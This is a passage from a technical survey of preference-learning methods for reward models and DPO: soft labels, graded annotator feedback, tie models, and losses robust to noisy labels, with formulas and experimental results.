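|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label, A wins | +0.50 | +0.40 | +0.12 |
| Soft label of 0.6 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.28 |
| Tie, coded as 0.5 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.38 |

A developer who kept all ten votes could also train on each of them separately. A vote for A pushes the margin by $1-\sigma(m)$ and a vote for B by $-\sigma(m)$, so the average push is

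$$\frac{6\,(1-\sigma(m)) - 4\,\sigma(m)}{10} = 0.6 - \sigma(m)$$

This average equals the push from the soft label. A majority label counts the four votes for B as votes for A, so the average becomes $1-\sigma(m)$, the push from the hard label. The soft label needs one pass over the text instead of ten. Training on each vote separately also gives the pair ten times the weight of a pair with a single vote, unless the developer divides each vote's loss by ten.

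Even a dataset with one vote per pair contains information about how much annotators disagree, because votes on similar pairs divide in roughly the same proportions as several votes on one pair would. A developer who pays for more annotators and then keeps only the majority label loses this information.

In DPO, a soft label of 0.6 can still greatly change the relative probabilities of the two responses. The margin is $\beta$ times the change in the log of their probability ratio, so a margin of 0.41 multiplies the ratio by $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.5$ that is a factor of 2.25, but with $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it is 58. A model that started out giving A and B equal probability would end up writing A 58 times as often as B, even though the soft label makes its implied preference match the six-to-four vote.

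### Graded labels from single annotators

Ten votes per pair are expensive. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, worked out when one annotator's graded answer can serve as a soft label. They convert each answer to a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for "same", and make a single assumption:

$$\mathbb{E}[Z \mid x, y_1, y_2] = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

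Individual answers about a pair of responses can be far off, but they must average out to the share of the population that prefers the first response. This requirement is modeled on Francis Galton's report on a contest to guess the weight of an ox, where 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198.

The soft-label loss is linear in $Z$, so every scale that meets the assumption gives the same expected loss. A finer scale therefore helps only when data is limited, because its labels vary less around their average. The table shows this for the landlord pair, assuming that each annotator picks one of the two available labels closest to 0.6.

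| Scale | Answers | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% A, 40% B | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| With "same" (0.5) added | 20% A, 80% same | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| With "slightly better" (0.8 or 0.2) added | 33% slightly A, 67% same | 0.6 | 0.02 |

Graded labels reduce the variance only if people use the middle of the scale. If six in ten people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, they will choose the end points on any scale and the variance stays at 0.24. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that graded labels are never worse than binary ones in terms of Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a family of models can fit random noise. That measure limits how much worse the models can perform on new data than in training.

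The experiments used a public dataset of about 80,000 pairs. A 27-billion-parameter reward model estimated the probability that each response would win. Labels were then drawn from those probabilities on different scales and used to train two small reward models, five times each.

| Labels | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
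| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Adding the "same" option produced most of the gain on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests whether a reward model ranks the better of two responses higher. The scale hardly mattered on pairs like those in training.

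These labels met the assumption by construction. The binary labels were sampled at random from the probabilities, so a pair with a probability of 0.8 got the wrong winner one time in five. The experiment therefore compares graded labels with single votes, and a majority vote would have been a stronger baseline. The large reward model ranked first on RewardBench at the time, and finer labels keep more of the information in its scores, which may explain why the benefit appears mainly on that benchmark.

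The second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties.

| Share of ties | Llama 1B, held-out pairs | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, held-out pairs | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2% | 76.6% | 93.6% | 83.2% |
| 25% | 93.4% | 76.7% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 93.4% | 75.5% | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 92.7% | 77.5% | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 34.3% | 44.2% | 48.1% | 49.3% |

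Only the data with 25% ties beat the tie-free data in all four columns, and its lead for Llama on RewardBench was a tenth of a point. A model trained only on ties can fit every label by giving all responses the same score, so it learns no ranking.

Ties improved the models' probabilities much more. Measured against the large model's probabilities, Gemma's loss fell from 6.48 without ties to 0.60 with 25% ties, and Llama's fell from 1.04 to 0.33. Both models trained without ties were so overconfident that they did worse than a model that answered 0.5 for every pair, which would score 0.69. Ties replaced clear pairs in this experiment, so a developer who stops discarding ties and keeps all the clear pairs should do slightly better.

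### When "slightly better" is the wrong number

Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the response. Without such an instruction, most annotators will presumably report how much better the response seems to them, rather than how many people would prefer it. Suppose two summaries are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. Everybody prefers the clean one but calls it slightly better, so the labels average 75% when the true share is 100%.

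The error can also go in the opposite direction when annotators disagree about a pair. If six people find A slightly better and four find B slightly better, the average is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.55, which is closer to a tie than A's 0.6 share of the vote. On the condolence notes, where people feel strongly in both directions, annotators would use the ends of the scale and the average would be about right.

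The instruction helps only if annotators can guess what other people think. When many people guess an ox's weight, their errors tend to cancel out because some guesses are too high and others too low. But annotators who share an education or a taste for long answers may all err in the same direction, and adding more annotators like them won't correct the error.

The numbers are a matter of choice. The suggested guideline puts "slightly better" at 0.75, while the five-level experiment used 0.8. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier scheme that used 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for four degrees of preference, and points out that the data don't determine these values.

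### Geometric averaging

By 2024, researchers had already put soft labels into DPO, in a method called conservative DPO (cDPO) that uses the loss given above. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) proposed a different way to use $p$. Its method, GDPO, replaces the chosen response's probability with a weighted geometric mean of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(y_w)^{p}\,\pi(y_l)^{1-p}$, and the rejected response's with the same mean with the weights swapped. Once the logarithms are taken, the loss reduces to

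$$-\log\sigma\big((2p-1)\,m\big)$$

The factor $2p-1$ is 1 for a certain winner, 0.2 for the landlord pair and 0 for an even split. It appears twice in the negative gradient of the loss with respect to the margin $m$, which is $(2p-1)\,\sigma(-(2p-1)m)$.

| Label and method | Push at a margin of −2 | Push at 0 | Push at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, cDPO | +0.48 | +0.10 | −0.28 |
| 0.6, GDPO | +0.12 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
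| 0.5, cDPO | +0.38 | 0 | −0.38 |
| 0.5, GDPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every pair starts DPO training at a margin of 0, where cDPO and GDPO have equal gradients. As training continues, cDPO stops at a margin of 0.41 on the landlord pair, whereas GDPO keeps widening the margin slowly and without limit. On an evenly split pair, cDPO brings any margin back to 0, while GDPO makes no update, which amounts to discarding the pair. GDPO is therefore closer to reweighting than to a soft target. It also makes updates smaller overall, so the team raised $\beta$ to compensate. On one dataset, GDPO worked best with $\beta$ at 0.3 and DPO with $\beta$ at 0.1. The higher value gives clear pairs even more weight.

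The argument for GDPO is that a model can predict preferences well and still write worse answers. In a toy problem with 100 actions, the training data had a peak among low-reward actions. cDPO learned the preferences accurately, but its most probable action stayed at that peak. DPO and GDPO exaggerated the rewards and came to favor actions with higher rewards. Exaggeration helps here because the model outputs its most probable answer. But a developer can get the same effect from cDPO by lowering $\beta$, since a smaller $\beta$ turns the same margin into a larger change in probabilities.

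To get soft labels for testing GDPO on language models, the team had PaLM 2-L, a Google model, compare each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its preference probabilities. On the popular preference datasets, the preferred response's probability was nearly always above 0.95, so the team wrote new pairs with less one-sided preferences. The table gives the share of answers that PaLM 2-L judged better than its own.

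| Data | DPO, hard labels | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, no label above 0.8 | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

GDPO beat hard labels by two or three points, but cDPO did badly where close contests were common, scoring 16 points below plain DPO on the last dataset. This counts against soft targets, but the set-up favoured hard labels. The same model supplied the labels and judged the answers, and a hard label always named the response that model preferred. There was no dissenting group for soft labels to represent, so overstating the judge's preference carried no penalty.

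The same team found that cDPO was the best of the three at predicting which of two responses the rater would prefer. DPO's accuracy fell from 94.0% on pairs like those in training to 61.6% when one response came from GPT-4. Reward models are used only to predict preferences, so the case for soft targets is stronger for them than for DPO.

### Ties in DPO

GDPO ignores an even split, but a model can learn from a tie not to favour either response. Chen and colleagues added ties to DPO using two models of paired comparison that predate language models by decades and give a tie its own probability.

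P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper assumed in 1967 that a judge can't perceive differences below a threshold $\alpha$ and declares a tie instead. With $\nu = e^{\alpha}$, this gives

$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma(m-\alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (\nu^2-1)\,\sigma(m-\alpha)\,\sigma(-m-\alpha)$$

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities:

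$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{2\nu e^{-m/2}}{1+e^{-m}+2\nu e^{-m/2}}$$

Chen and colleagues chose $\nu = 3$ for Rao-Kupper and $\nu = 1$ for Davidson, so that two equally good responses tie half the time.

| Outcome | Rao-Kupper, margin 0 | Rao-Kupper, margin 2 | Davidson, margin 0 | Davidson, margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response wins | 25% | 71% | 25% | 53% |
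| Tie | 50% | 25% | 50% | 39% |
| Rejected response wins | 25% | 4% | 25% | 7% |

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes how the Davidson and Rao-Kupper models of ties differ. Davidson's model separates whether a comparison is decisive from which option wins, so the odds among decisive votes are the same as under Bradley-Terry, 7.4 to 1 at a margin of 2. In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold affects both, and the odds at that margin are about 16 to 1.

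For a pair labelled as a tie, the gradient of the Rao-Kupper log-likelihood with respect to the margin $m$ is $\sigma(\alpha-m)-\sigma(\alpha+m)$. This is −0.67 at a margin of 2, +0.67 at −2, and 0 at 0, so training moves the margin toward zero. Davidson's model also moves it toward zero, but its gradient is about a third as large, at −0.23 for a margin of 2.

With $\nu = 1$, Davidson's formulas simplify to $\sigma(m/2)^2$ for a win and $2\,\sigma(m/2)\,\sigma(-m/2)$ for a tie. These are the probabilities that two independent voters both pick the chosen response and that they split, respectively. Apart from a constant, the resulting loss is twice the ordinary soft-label loss at half the margin, with wins labelled 1 and ties labelled 0.5. The Davidson results therefore also apply to soft-labelled ties with a smaller $\beta$.

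In the translation experiments, a 7-billion-parameter model produced 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them against a reference. The best and worst translations made a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores made a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, the team first ran DPO on the full dataset, then treated each post's smallest-margin pair as a tie. About 15% of the summary pairs and half of the translation pairs were ties.

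Adding the ties to plain DPO, with the marginally better response as the winner, made both translations and summaries worse. Under the soft-label formula, the correct margin for an even split is 0, but training on a hard label keeps pushing the margin up. The winners of tied pairs follow no pattern that a model could learn, and in the Chinese-to-English runs the margins on those pairs barely rose. Their gradient weights therefore stayed high throughout the run, and the margins on clear pairs grew much less than they did without ties.

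The two tie-aware versions did not suffer this loss. With ties included, they matched the quality that plain DPO reached on clear pairs alone, but they did not produce better translations or summaries than the best plain DPO runs. They also drifted less from the starting model, which is useful because drift can damage abilities that the preference data doesn't test.

The restraint also appears on held-out translation pairs. The table is for $\beta = 0.1$. Its last two columns give the share of clear and tied pairs that each model classified correctly. Classification uses Davidson's formulas for the Davidson version and Rao-Kupper's for the others.

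| Training | Average margin, clear pairs | Standard deviation of margins, tied pairs | Clear pairs recognised | Ties recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, ties added | 2.4 | 4.8 | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| Rao-Kupper DPO, ties added | 2.9 | 1.3 | 74.5% | 71.7% |
| Davidson DPO, ties added | 4.6 | 2.0 | 79.6% | 67.9% |

DPO trained without ties had an average margin near zero on tied pairs, but only because large positive and negative margins cancelled out. On any single pair it strongly favoured one of two equally good translations.

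All these ties come from automatic scores and mean that two responses are about equally good. But a pair on which people are firmly divided also has a margin near 0, so both models predict that half the annotators will call it a tie, although none of them would. Distributional reward models can represent such a pair because they predict the spread of scores as well as the average.

### Using the strength that annotators state

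Liu, Pan and colleagues objected that the Rao-Kupper model adds a parameter to tune and handles only three outcomes, when companies already collect more. Many datasets grade a preference from "slightly" to "much" better, and by 2024 developers had several ways of putting those grades into the loss. The table compares how strongly each one affects the margin. "Slightly better" and "much better" count as 1 and 3 for the margin and scaled losses, and as 0.75 and 0.95 for soft labels.

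| Loss | Slightly better, margin 0 | Slightly better, margin 3 | Much better, margin 0 | Much better, margin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, $-\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Margin, $-\log\sigma(m-k)$ | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Scaled, $-k\log\sigma(m)$ | 0.50 | 0.05 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Soft label | 0.25 | −0.20 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

The margin loss, introduced with Meta's Llama 2, works like the Fudan group's adaptive margin but takes the preference strength from annotators. The scaled loss has the same effect as repeating pairs with a strong preference in the data. Only the soft label narrows the reward gap between two responses when it is too wide for a slight preference.

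*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scaled loss and compared it with the plain and margin versions on 6,766 pairs. The reward models had 70 billion parameters and were trained from either a chat model or a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings. The paper also tried the three losses in DPO.

| Loss | RewardBench, from the chat model | RewardBench, from the helpfulness model | AlpacaEval 2 after DPO | Arena-Hard after DPO |
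|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

Reward models trained with the scaled loss scored about one point higher than those trained with the plain loss. In DPO, the differences were well within the benchmarks' margins of error.

The data for this test contained almost no disagreement. The Nvidia team filtered the votes by the rules it later used for HelpSteer3-Preference and left out the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to 0. The votes kept for a pair could differ by at most two points, so the only possible opposing votes were −1 and +1, and any mix of three such votes averages to a number that rounds to 0. The three votes therefore agreed on the winner in every remaining pair that had three counted votes. The result supports giving strong preferences more weight when annotators agree, but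 it doesn't apply to pairs on which they split six to four.

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict it, but none of the eight losses tested there uses stated strength. Liu, Zeng and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter reward model with each loss and found the plain one best, at 93.8 on RewardBench. Five of the alternatives scored between 92.9 and 93.7, one that forces a fixed gap scored 92.3, and one that scores each response separately scored 87.6. The alternatives change how the loss treats hard pairs or how wide a gap it requires, but they apply the same rule to every pair. A reward model also chose the winner in about three quarters of the training pairs, so no annotator had stated a strength for them.

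### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Afsharrad and colleagues compared the margin, scaled and soft-label losses with ordinal regression, which fits thresholds along with the reward model and so doesn't need hand-picked numbers. A reward gap near zero corresponds to "about equal", a gap between the first two positive thresholds to "slightly better", a gap between the next two to "better", and so on. Training on a "slightly better" label moves the gap towards the middle of that label's range, whether the gap is too small or too large. A soft label has much the same effect, but in ordinal regression the data determine where the range lies. With only three outcomes and thresholds at equal distances from zero, the method is the Rao-Kupper model.

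The experiments used three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy, with results for the symmetric-threshold version in the last column.

| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft label | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
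| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

Among the three older losses, the scaled loss ranked first in three of the six rows and second in the rest, while the soft label ranked first in two and last in four. This fits the scaled loss's advantage in 2024, though the margin loss beat it by 4.5 points with Llama on HelpSteer2. Learned thresholds came first in three rows and were never far behind in the others, which makes them a safer choice.

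They also report that when their model ranks two responses wrongly, the average gap between the rewards is 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the plain loss. Some of this difference could come from the scale of the rewards, because the method penalises large thresholds, which keeps all its rewards small. Dividing every reward by ten would shrink the gaps tenfold without correcting any rankings. A better argument for learned thresholds is that they tolerate annotators who use the rating scale differently from what the developer intended. When the team shifted the training labels by one level, RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, close to the 84.3% on clean labels. Annotators who say "slightly better" too readily would do little harm to this method, but they would bias a soft label fixed at 0.75.

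In DPO, stated preference strength has continued to add little. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* compared many variants on HelpSteer3, with a reward model as the judge. The margin loss won 50.6% of 800 comparisons with plain DPO for a 1-billion-parameter model, no better than chance, and 54.8% for an 8-billion-parameter one. MMPO, which turns strength into soft labels, won 49.1% and 45.8%, respectively. The 45.8% result is significantly worse than plain DPO and consistent with cDPO's results in 2024, though the team had not fully tuned the rival methods.

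Adjusting the loss for each prompt gave much larger gains. The team trained five auxiliary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measured how far each pair's margin on the unseen fifth fell short of its stated strength. A small network learned to predict a scale between 0.5 and 2 from the prompt, and the loss divides the shortfall by this scale. Pairs from prompts with a large scale have a flatter loss, which is appropriate if annotators' answers to those prompts are noisier. For the 8-billion-parameter model, stated margins with a correction for response length had a 56.6% win rate against plain DPO, and adding the learned scale raised this to 65.3%. The team cautions that the scale may reflect the auxiliary models' errors as well as annotators' uncertainty.

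*ResponseRank* (2025) compared two measures of preference strength, one inferred from annotator agreement and one stated by the annotators, using MultiPref, which records both. Its method learns from how pairs rank by strength rather than from fixed strength values. With strength inferred from agreement, accuracy on RewardBench rose by 3.0 points over the plain loss, and the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the plain loss's final score. With stated strength, the gain was 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. Part of the gap arises because most pairs had the same stated strength, which left few pairs to rank. Still, a developer who can afford several annotators per pair probably gains more by keeping their separate votes than by asking each of them how strong their preference is.

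## Noise-robust losses and per-example weights

Most preference datasets record only one choice per pair, so there are no votes to turn into a soft label. A developer who suspects errors can still account for them in the loss. The simplest losses assume that every recorded choice is equally likely to be reversed, while others estimate during training how reliable each pair's label is.

### One flip rate for every pair

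Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of pairs with a reversed label, and write $L(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the DPO loss at margin $m$. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell described in a 2023 note, is label smoothing applied to DPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) + \varepsilon\,L(-m)$$

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the reversed loss instead of adding it:

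$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rob}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(m) - \varepsilon\,L(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Robust DPO adapts a correction that Natarajan and others published in 2013 for classifiers trained on noisy labels. At a flip rate of 10%, the conservative loss is $0.9\,L(m) + 0.1\,L(-m)$ and the robust loss is $1.125\,L(m) - 0.125\,L(-m)$.

The subtraction makes the robust loss equal, on average, to the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels, $L(m)$, where $m$ is now the margin in favour of the truly better response. Nine times in ten the label is correct, and the robust loss is $1.125\,L(m) - 0.125\,L(-m)$. One time in ten the label is flipped, and the robust loss is $1.125\,L(-m) - 0.125\,L(m)$. On average, the coefficient of $L(m)$ is 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1, and the coefficient of $L(-m)$ is zero.

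The same sum for the conservative loss gives $0.82\,L(m) + 0.18\,L(-m)$. Plain DPO on the noisy data gives $0.9\,L(m) + 0.1\,L(-m)$, because the flips have already softened the labels. Conservative DPO softens them a second time, so it moves further from the clean loss. It can still keep a model from fitting individual wrong labels too closely, but it doesn't undo their average effect.

Robust DPO has two drawbacks. It pushes up the margin on every pair, including reversed ones, with weight $\sigma(-m) + 0.125$, compared with $\sigma(-m)$ for plain DPO. Because this weight never falls below 0.125, a model that can memorize its training pairs can keep lowering the loss indefinitely by widening every recorded margin. Robust DPO also needs more pairs than plain DPO needs with clean labels, by a factor that Chowdhury and colleagues estimate at about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, which is 1.6 at a 10%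 flip rate and 25 at 40%.

They tested the losses by training GPT-2 Large, a small language model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the true rewards, and they reversed 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for plain DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. The averages predict this order, because at a 40% flip rate the target preference is 0.6 for plain DPO and only 0.52 for conservative DPO. With a separate reward model and reinforcement learning, though, the conservative loss scored higher than the plain one (0.87 compared with 0.78), and the robust loss scored 0.94.

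The robust DPO paper also tested the method on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where the true flip rate is unknown, by trying four rates and keeping the best, 10%. Llama-2-7B's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses improved by 51% over the starting model, compared with 46% for plain DPO and 39% for conservative DPO. Conservative DPO used the rate chosen for robust DPO, so the comparison somewhat favours the paper's own method.

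Later papers do not always distinguish between the two losses. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) calls the conservative formula "rDPO", the usual abbreviation for robust DPO.

### Random slips and real disagreement

A single flip rate describes misclicks well, since a tired annotator can click on the wrong response in any pair, but it describes ambiguity badly. The table shows the preference that each loss trains a model towards at a flip rate of 10%, for different shares of recorded choices favouring the more popular response on similar pairs.

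| Choices for the popular response | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If everyone prefers the same response and one click in ten is a slip, the 90% row applies and robust DPO restores the true value. But on the landlord question, where six in ten people sincerely prefer the short answer, the target of 0.60 is already correct. Robust DPO counts some of the minority votes as mistakes and raises the target to 0.63. Conservative DPO lowers it to 0.58, and changes the targets for unanimous pairs the most. Neither loss adds the extra caution that a developer might want for divided pairs.

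The robust column uses the same formula that Gordon and colleagues applied to slips in toxicity votes. They estimated a separate slip rate for each group of comments with similar votes, because people contradict themselves more on close cases. A loss with one rate for the whole dataset doesn't adjust for this.

Errors that follow a pattern cause more damage than random ones. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, simulated flips that depend on features of the pair, such as the length of its responses, and reversed every pair whose simulated flip probability was above 0.8. Their own method, FA-DPO, estimates a flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair from such features and uses the loss

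$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_x)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_x\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

The table gives the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs without added flips.

| Training loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 68.2% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Conservative DPO | 67.2% | 59.0% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO | 70.1% | 61.7% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 69.8% | 70.8% |

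When 40% of labels were flipped, the methods that assume a uniform flip rate performed close to chance. Robust DPO fell below chance, which is consistent with its strong updates on wrong labels. If most pairs with long responses have reversed labels, a model learns the reversed preference for long responses, and a uniform correction can't account for the higher error rate in that part of the data.

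The test favors FA-DPO, though, because a logistic model of the pair's features generated the flips and FA-DPO fits a logistic model of length to find them. Real annotators' mistakes may follow patterns that length doesn't capture. The collapse in accuracy also affected the models' writing less than one would expect. Plain DPO's win rate over the starting model was 67.0% without added flips and 64.4% with 40% of labels flipped.

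FA-DPO also handles ambiguity through its loss, effectively discarding the most ambiguous pairs. When a pair's estimated flip probability is one half, its loss is constant, so the pair has no effect on training.

### Weights inferred from the model's own margin

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, treat the correctness of each label as an unknown that the model can estimate. They use expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between guessing hidden values and refitting the model to those guesses. Each annotator $k$ has a reliability $\eta_k$, the share of that person's labels that are correct. For a pair with margin $m$, the probability that the label is correct follows from Bayes' rule:

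$$w = \frac{\sigma(m)\,\eta_k}{\sigma(m)\,\eta_k + \sigma(-m)\,(1-\eta_k)}$$

The method then applies the ordinary soft-label loss to the pair, with $w$ as the target. After each batch, it moves $\eta_k$ towards the average $w$ of the annotator's labels. If the model starts with no preference ($m = 0$), $w$ equals $\eta_k$ and the method acts like label smoothing. As training proceeds, $w$ rises for labels that match the model's preference and falls for those that conflict with it.

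The next table shows how hard each loss pushes towards the recorded winner, for a flip rate of 10% (a reliability of 0.9).

| Margin | Plain DPO | Conservative DPO | Robust DPO | RE-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.11 | 0.12 |
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 | 0.02 |

Conservative DPO and robust DPO each shift the gradient weight of every pair by a constant. RE-PO barely changes the weight of pairs whose labels match the model's preferences, but gives almost no weight to pairs whose labels strongly contradict those preferences, which are the pairs that plain DPO weights most.

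One pair from an UltraFeedback-based dataset received a $w$ of 0.037. The prompt described a South Korean historical film and asked for its category as a number from 1 to 14, with no other text. Both responses gave the correct number, 13. The rejected response added a short explanation, while the chosen one invented further questions and answered several of them wrongly, so the recorded preference is almost certainly a mistake. If the estimated reliability was 0.9, the pair's push was about 0.03, a thirtieth of its push under plain DPO.

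When the reliability is above one half, RE-PO ignores suspect pairs rather than flipping them. The push is $w - \sigma(m)$, and because the method recomputes $w$ from the current model at every step, $w$ always stays above $\sigma(m)$. The push therefore shrinks towards zero but never changes sign. Cao and colleagues describe a $w$ near zero as reversing the direction of training, but their update rule does not do this in this case.

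In the main experiments, RE-PO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 28.5% to 35.5% for a Mistral 7B chat model and from 40.8% to 44.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Label smoothing reached 29.7% and 41.3% on the same models, and robust DPO reached 28.1% and 37.3%. The Mistral gain depends heavily on the starting reliability. A value of 0.9 gave 35.5%, while 0.99, 0.75 and 0.55 each gave about 31%. If 0.9 was chosen because it did best on this benchmark, it is safer to expect a gain of about 3 points than 7.

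These datasets don't identify annotators, so a single reliability value covered all the labels, and only the model's margin distinguished one pair from another. On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, RE-PO improved the length-controlled win rate by 3.0 points for Mistral and 4.4 for Llama. It also gave some annotators much lower reliability than others. But reliability here means agreement with the model, which mostly learns the majority's preferences, so an annotator who consistently likes short answers could look as unreliable as one who clicks at random.

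*ROPO* (2024) addresses the same weakness in DPO by adding a second loss term that makes the weighting more conservative and by repeatedly filtering out suspect pairs. According to Cho and colleagues, Dr.DPO controls how much training relies on each pair by using distributionally robust optimization, which prepares a model for data that differs from its training set. Any method that uses the model's margin to identify wrong labels can flag valid ones, because a wrong label, a hard distinction and a sincere minority choice can all produce the same negative margin.

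Weights can also vary within a response. In *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2025) reduce the weight of tokens that closely match a token in the other response. They report gains over DPO of up to 8.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on Arena-Hard. By "ambiguous" they mean content that both responses share. Like the CHES filter, their method addresses similarity and leaves contested labels as they are. Readers could disagree over which of two condolence notes is better even if the notes have little wording in common.

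### PLC-DPO: keep, reverse or neutralize

PLC-DPO, which Cho and colleagues published in August 2026, goes further than lowering weights. It gives every pair a mixture of three states. In the *clean* state the recorded preference is right, in the *flip* state it is reversed, and in the *tie* state it says too little to justify a strong preference. Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the usual DPO margin $m$ for each pair in the batch.
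2. Standardize it as $z = (m-\mu)/s$, where $\mu$ and $s$ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of recent margins.
3. Score the three states as $\log\pi_{\text{clean}} + z/\tau_d$, $\log\pi_{\text{flip}} - z/\tau_d$ and $\log\pi_{\text{tie}} - |z|/\tau_t$. The $\pi$ terms are fixed starting weights, and $\tau_d$ and $\tau_t$ set how sharply the scores respond to $z$.
4. Exponentiate the scores and rescale them to add up to one, which gives the weights $q_{\text{clean}}$, $q_{\text{flip}}$ and $q_{\text{tie}}$.
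5. Combine three losses with these weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}} = q_{\text{clean}}\,L(m) + q_{\text{flip}}\,L(-m) + q_{\text{tie}}\,\log\!\big(1+e^{|m|}\big)$$

The first loss is ordinary DPO and the second is DPO on the flipped pair. The third is smallest at a margin of 0, so it pulls the margin towards 0 from either side.

The combined loss doesn't take over at once. For the first 7% of training the model learns from plain DPO alone, since its margins are not yet informative. After this warm-up, a *gate* mixes the two losses:

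$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\gamma C)\,L(m) + \gamma C\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PLC}}, \qquad C = \left(\frac{\max q - 1/3}{2/3}\right)^{\kappa}$$

Here $\gamma$ rises on a schedule to a maximum of 0.85, and $\kappa$ is 0.8. $C$ is 1 if one of the three states is certain and 0 if all three are equally likely, so an unclear case gets plain DPO.

The table gives an example for a batch whose margins have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. It uses the settings from the main experiments and equal starting weights, which are an assumption because the paper doesn't specify them.

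| Margin | $z$ | Clean | Flip | Tie | Push, plain DPO | Push, PLC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | +0.18 | +0.18 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | +0.38 | +0.38 |
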